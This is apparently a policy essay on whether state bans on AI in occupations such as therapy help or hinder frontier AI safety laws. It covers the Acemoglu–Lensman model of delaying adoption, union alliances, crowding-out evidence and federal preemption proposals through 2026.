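Supporters of slowing AI often say delay would give researchers, regulators and workers more time to prepare. In *AI & Jobs*, the policy writer Anton Leicht agrees that barring AI from more kinds of work would slow its adoption, if only because firms would be unsure what was legal. But Leicht expects firms to find workarounds, and economies with strict barriers to fall behind their competitors.

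Even if a ban slows adoption, the extra time may not help with catastrophic risk. A ban on AI therapists gives therapists more time to adapt and licensing boards more time to write rules, but laboratories still train more capable models on much the same schedule, so no one gets more time to learn how to control them. Some of the dangers that frontier safety laws address, such as theft of a model's weights, can also arise before the public has used the model.

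Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) make a more careful argument for delay in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, but at first nobody knows whether it will. A disaster would damage every sector that uses the new technology, and some of those sectors couldn't switch back.

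In simplified notation, a sector should switch only if

*G* > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *S*.

- *G* is the extra output the sector would gain now, per year.
- *μ* is the current probability that the technology is the kind that leads to disaster.
- *λ* is the rate at which disaster strikes if it is, such as 5% a year.
- *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back afterwards.
- *S* is the total loss from being stuck, which includes both the damage and the output the old technology would have produced.

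Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, so *μ* falls. In the paper's numerical example, *μ* starts at 20% and *λ* is 5% a year, so by Bayes' rule *μ* falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Meanwhile, *G* grows as the new technology improves relative to the old one. Sectors where AI could do little damage have a small *S* and should switch first, while the most dangerous sectors should wait until *μ* is very low.

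In the example, every sector should have switched to the new technology after about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, the wait rises to almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and the benefits lost during a short delay are small compared with the huge benefits that come later.

Private firms switch too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector would correct this, but a government may not know enough to set one. Acemoglu and Lensman show that barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date can still be better than leaving firms alone. To prove this, they assume that firms in every sector bear less than the full damage and that sectors differ only in how much damage they could suffer.

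This argument supports some sector deployment bans, but it doesn't fit the existing ones well. States have banned AI therapy largely through their power to license therapists, without comparing the lasting damage AI could do in different sectors. Deploying a therapy app also seems fairly easy to reverse, since a company can withdraw it overnight, as Woebot's did. Under this model, a government would do better to start by banning AI from work where mistakes are both severe and hard to undo, such as running a power grid.

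The model also assumes that a disaster harms only the sectors that have adopted the technology. But a cyberattack using a stolen AI model could shut down a hospital that had never used AI. Better security at the laboratory might prevent such an attack, but keeping AI out of hospitals would not.

The assumption about learning matters even more. In the model, people find out whether the technology is dangerous by waiting, no matter how few sectors use it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might increase the risk or help people learn, and that trying the technology in a few sectors first might be worthwhile. If people learn only from use, *μ* would stay at 20% throughout a complete ban.

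The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. The researchers got the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, which was about 10%, to include lesser disasters. They also assumed that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so switching brings no benefit at first. With the slower rate of improvement, their formula implies that no sector should switch for about 18 years, which is hard to reconcile with the benefits many people already get from AI.

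### Alliances with unions

Unions have members and political connections that most AI safety groups lack, so an alliance could help pass frontier safety laws. The best-known example is the campaign for California's SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. The bill would have required companies that spent over $100 million training a model to publish a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent disasters. Leicht notes in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that safety advocates sought help from SAG-AFTRA, the union of film and television performers. The union urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, but he vetoed it in September 2024.

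The union's support did not prevent the veto, although one veto is not enough evidence that such alliances are useless. SB 1047 did not bar AI from acting or any other occupation, so safety groups can evidently win a union's support without backing an occupational ban, though a union may ask for more in return next time.

Leicht sees a drawback in each choice safety advocates have. If they side with threatened workers, they will find it harder to persuade officials who want AI to advance quickly. If they side with the technology industry, a public backlash against AI could defeat their proposals too. Staying neutral avoids both problems but may leave them without a party willing to put political effort into expensive safety measures. Neutrality is also hard to maintain, because one group that takes sides can make the others look partisan.

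In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal bill called the Great American AI Act. It combined rules for frontier developers with a requirement that employers give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that labour groups opposed the draft, as did groups representing industry and civil society. This suggests that adding a benefit for workers to a safety bill may not be enough to win unions over. It is not evidence that unions reject safety rules, because the draft would also have blocked some state laws.

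### Jobs as a safety problem

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argue that safety research should cover the loss of work itself. Their most relevant point for catastrophic risk is that widespread automation could weaken human control even if no model ever disobeys an instruction. People influence society partly through votes and purchases, and partly because institutions need their work. A government or company that can replace its workers with AI has less reason to listen to them.

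Research found that online job posts for writing and coding fell 21% after ChatGPT's release, and posts for image creation fell 17% after image generators appeared. These are large falls, but they come from an online labour market where clients can easily switch from a freelancer to a chatbot, so they don't show that work in general is disappearing.

Occupational bans are a poor answer to the reasonable worry about power. Only about a fifth of American workers have a licence. Bans based on licensing would protect the bargaining power of doctors and lawyers but do nothing for the writers and programmers in Hazra and colleagues' figures. Their recommendations include support for displaced workers, payment for people whose creative work trains AI, and a wider range of voices in AI policy. A government could adopt all of these without barring AI from any job.

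### Badly aimed rules and sudden jumps

Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI oppose joining campaigns to protect jobs because they think the rules those campaigns want would make AI safer only by luck. Developers need computing power, data and algorithms, and restricting just one of these changes the kind of AI they build as well as the speed. For example, if copyright law limited training to very old books, safety researchers could lose data they need to make models behave well.

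This objection is stronger against copyright rules than against occupational bans, which do not affect any of the three inputs. An occupational ban is more likely to do nothing for safety than to make models more dangerous, although it could discourage laboratories from improving their models' answers in the banned field.

The same critics worry about lock-in, where a poor rule is hard to replace with a better one. Licensing laws do tend to last, and the EU took almost eight years to change its treatment of gene-edited crops. But an occupational ban doesn't take the place of a frontier safety law, so Illinois could pass SB 315 without first repealing its therapy ban. Lock-in is a more serious worry for frontier safety laws, because Congress might replace them with a weak national standard and leave it unchanged for years.

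Even the critics accept that there may be no time to wait for a well-designed rule if very powerful AI is only a few years away. The legal scholar Peter Salib wrote in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025) that many people close to the industry expected AI to be smarter than most knowledge workers in well under four years. On that timetable, it makes sense to accept an imperfect safety law, but less sense to spend scarce time on a ban that hardly affects what laboratories build.

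Defenders of alliances answer that safety groups should show campaigners a well-designed proposal and work with those who like it, rather than assume they will be unreasonable. Anger about lost jobs will probably grow whether or not safety groups get involved, and it may produce worse laws if they stay away. Defenders also point to climate policy, where scientists and campaigners who kept their distance from each other both became less effective. These are good reasons to talk to unions and offer them something better than a ban.

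Another objection is that bans create an overhang, a stock of unused capability that can cause a sudden jump in adoption when the ban ends. Suppose a state bans AI from tax preparation in 2026 and lifts the ban in 2031. Firms that would otherwise have adopted five years of improvements gradually might all switch to the 2031 software within months, and thousands of tax preparers could lose their jobs in a single season.

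A state can reduce the jump by lifting the ban in stages, as Oregon did with petrol pumps and California is doing with trucks. There may also be little overhang in fields like therapy, where people keep using general chatbots despite the ban. The jump would mainly affect workers and customers, because the laboratory would already have had the more capable model, with any catastrophic risk it posed, during the ban.

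### Learning from use, and protection presented as safety

Ordinary use reveals failures that tests miss, so keeping AI out of a job can also keep regulators from learning about its faults. California missed out on test reports while it kept heavy driverless trucks off its roads. Frontier safety laws don't make up for this, because a wrong diagnosis or a bad tax return is far too minor to count as a critical safety incident.

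But when a product fails, it harms customers, who may not know they are taking part in an experiment. Vermont's therapy ban offers a reasonable compromise by exempting studies that an ethics board has approved. Researchers can still closely monitor a few hundred volunteers, which may teach them more than thousands of private conversations that nobody reviews.

Bans can also damage the reputation of safety rules in general. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how "bootleggers and Baptists" could support the same law. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers wanted the ban because it closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also enriched the bootleggers.

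South Carolina's optometrists warned the public about missed eye disease while warning each other about a threat to their profession. If legislators mostly hear about the dangers of AI from professions that would lose income to it, they may come to distrust anyone who warns about AI, including people worried about biological weapons. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

Salib's view is a small piece of evidence that people who are sceptical of AI regulation in general can still support safety laws. He calls the average AI bill "horrible", but he supported the RAISE Act because it was narrow, flexible and aimed at disasters. Frontier safety laws also have fewer obvious supporters who stand to profit from them. No profession earns more when OpenAI publishes a safety framework, and large developers gain little advantage over small rivals from duties that apply only to large developers.

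### Whether job politics crowds out safety laws

Leicht argues that concern about jobs could draw political attention away from other AI issues. Voters notice when people around them lose work, and politicians have long promised to protect jobs. Catastrophic risk is more abstract and has no familiar precedent. When OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion computing project, at the White House in January 2025, reporters repeatedly asked about employment. Leicht later warned that if experts had no workable policy on jobs, politicians would turn to simpler ideas, such as copying the dockworkers' limits on automation, and would stop consulting the experts.

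If occupational bans crowded out frontier safety laws, we would expect few states to have both. Using the seven therapy laws counted earlier, the states divide as follows:

| | Frontier safety law | No frontier safety law |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy ban | Illinois | Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont |
| No therapy ban | California, New York | The other 41 states |

Illinois appears to be the only state with both an AI therapy ban and a frontier safety law. An overlap this small is about what we would expect by chance, so it is not good evidence that the bans crowd out safety laws. If three of the 50 states adopted frontier safety laws at random, the average overlap with the seven states that have therapy bans would be 3 × 7 / 50 = 0.42 states, and there would be a 37% chance of at least one overlap.

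There are so few of these laws that one governor's decision could change the result. If Newsom had signed California's therapy ban, two of the three states with frontier safety laws would also have had a therapy ban. With eight therapy bans, at least that much overlap would occur by chance only about 6% of the time, so the same calculation would have suggested that the two kinds of law go together. The calculation also treats states as interchangeable, but California, New York and Illinois are large, Democratic-led states with busy legislatures, which could make them more likely to pass AI laws of every kind.

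Three legislatures that took up occupational bans also passed frontier safety bills. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025 and enacted SB 315 less than a year later, so the ban did not end the legislature's interest in AI. California's legislature passed SB 53 in 2025 and then approved a therapy ban almost unanimously in 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while its bill on professional advice was waiting for a vote. We can't know whether the three would have passed stronger safety laws if nobody had been campaigning about therapy or legal advice.

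Crowding out may also be hard to see because legislative databases don't list bills that were never drafted. A legislator who spends the spring on a therapy bill, for example, may never draft one on frontier safety. Researchers could compare legislators' work before and after an occupational bill reached their committee, or ask staff in states like Maine whether anyone had proposed a frontier safety law and why it did not advance.

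In Congress, concern about catastrophic risk grew in 2026 instead of disappearing. Bullock reports that Trahan supported the Great American AI Act because of Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials that April. Leicht's prediction has therefore not come true at the national level, but it hasn't been properly tested either, because it is mainly about what happens once many voters blame AI for losing their jobs. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI of any kind was rarely a headline issue in the November midterm elections.

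### How Congress has treated the two kinds of law

Preemption is when a national law cancels or blocks state laws on the same subject. Occupational bans could hurt frontier safety laws if they annoyed Congress or the technology industry enough to bring about a preemption law that blocked both. The main federal attempts have treated the two kinds of law quite differently:

| Attempt | State frontier safety laws | State occupational bans on AI | Result |
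|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Blocked | Blocked if they single out AI | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Possible targets | Possible targets | Lawsuits, but no power to cancel laws by itself |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Blocked | Partly blocked | Recommendation to Congress |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Replaced by federal rules | Mostly left alone | Discussion draft |
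| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties blocked | Apparently left alone | In House committee |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overridden | Unclear | Under negotiation |

The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restricted AI, for ten years in the original version and five in a later compromise. It exempted laws that apply generally, so a state could probably still have used an old medical licensing act against a chatbot, as Pennsylvania later did, but it could not have enforced a new act that named AI therapy. At the time, no state had a frontier safety law and the first bans on AI therapy were only just becoming law, so neither can have done much to prompt the moratorium.

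According to LawAI, a research institute, Donald Trump's executive order that December created a task force to sue states and told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws. States on the list could lose federal money for broadband. The department had not published the list by late June 2026, according to Jung (2026) in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. The task force's first success was against Colorado's broad law on AI and discrimination. It joined a lawsuit by xAI, and a court blocked enforcement within days.

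The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to go further and stop states from regulating AI development at all, which would rule out all three frontier safety laws. It also asked Congress to stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything "lawful if performed without AI". CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* lists these and a third area in which the framework would bar state laws, developers' liability for what other people do with their models.

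The rule on lawful activity would threaten part of Illinois's therapy ban. The state could still forbid chatbots to offer psychotherapy, because unlicensed people may not offer it either. But the act's ban on using AI to judge a client's emotional state would be vulnerable, because a licensed therapist may lawfully do that without AI. So would a law requiring a driver in every truck, because hauling freight is lawful without AI. States might defend their bans as consumer protection, since the framework lets them enforce general consumer protection laws.

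The Great American AI Act distinguished more clearly between developing AI and using it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment. A document from Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois frontier safety laws would be "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the new national standards. A state could therefore have kept a ban on AI therapists but lost control of its own rules on catastrophic risk.

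The line between development and use is not always clear. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, not just at its wording. The Supreme Court once struck down a Californian ban on selling certain meat because the ban effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state could not regulate training through a law written as a rule about use. Illinois's therapy ban would probably survive, because an app maker can comply by blocking users in the state. A law like New York's original bill on professional advice would be less likely to survive if a general chatbot had to be retrained to comply.

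Safety groups disliked the draft even though it contained many rules they wanted. Roll Call quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, as saying the draft would turn a minimum standard for state laws into a maximum. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, because it would let a federal agency license auditors and set minimum standards for companies' reports. He still thought it would do more harm than good as written, mainly because it would block state laws that might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029 as AI grew more dangerous.

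Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risk from frontier AI. In exchange, the federal government could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

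Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, so the terms of any deal may change again.

### Whether the bans became an argument for preemption

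Supporters of preemption have mostly complained about a "patchwork" of state laws and rarely about occupational bans. In a letter, Rep. Gabe Evans and another Republican, Nick Langworthy, asked the Commerce Department to act against three laws: Colorado's AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and a New York City law on hiring software (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The letter didn't mention a ban on AI in therapy or any other occupation. That omission is weak evidence by itself, because Evans and Langworthy wrote about their home states, and neither state had a therapy ban in force at the time. But S&P Global reported that the most likely federal target in Illinois was its law on biometric data, although the state's therapy ban had been in force for months. The White House framework doesn't name any occupational bans either.

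Bans may still have helped the case for preemption by adding to the number of state laws. The letter cited 145 AI-related laws states enacted in 2025. The Nevada and Illinois therapy bans were probably two of them, about 1.4% of the total. If every state restricted AI in a dozen occupations, the complaint about a patchwork of state laws would be much stronger, and Congress might be less careful to separate those restrictions from frontier safety laws.

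Occupational bans could also have the opposite effect. Professions, unions, child-safety groups and people worried about catastrophe all have reason to oppose a broad preemption law, because it threatens laws they support. Bullock argues that blocking laws with such powerful supporters makes little political sense. But if Congress blocks only rules on AI development and leaves those groups' laws alone, frontier safety laws may lose some of their defenders. Labour groups opposed the June draft even though it spared laws on AI use, which suggests that frontier safety laws had not yet lost their support. Their response to the much narrower FRONTIER Act would be a better test.
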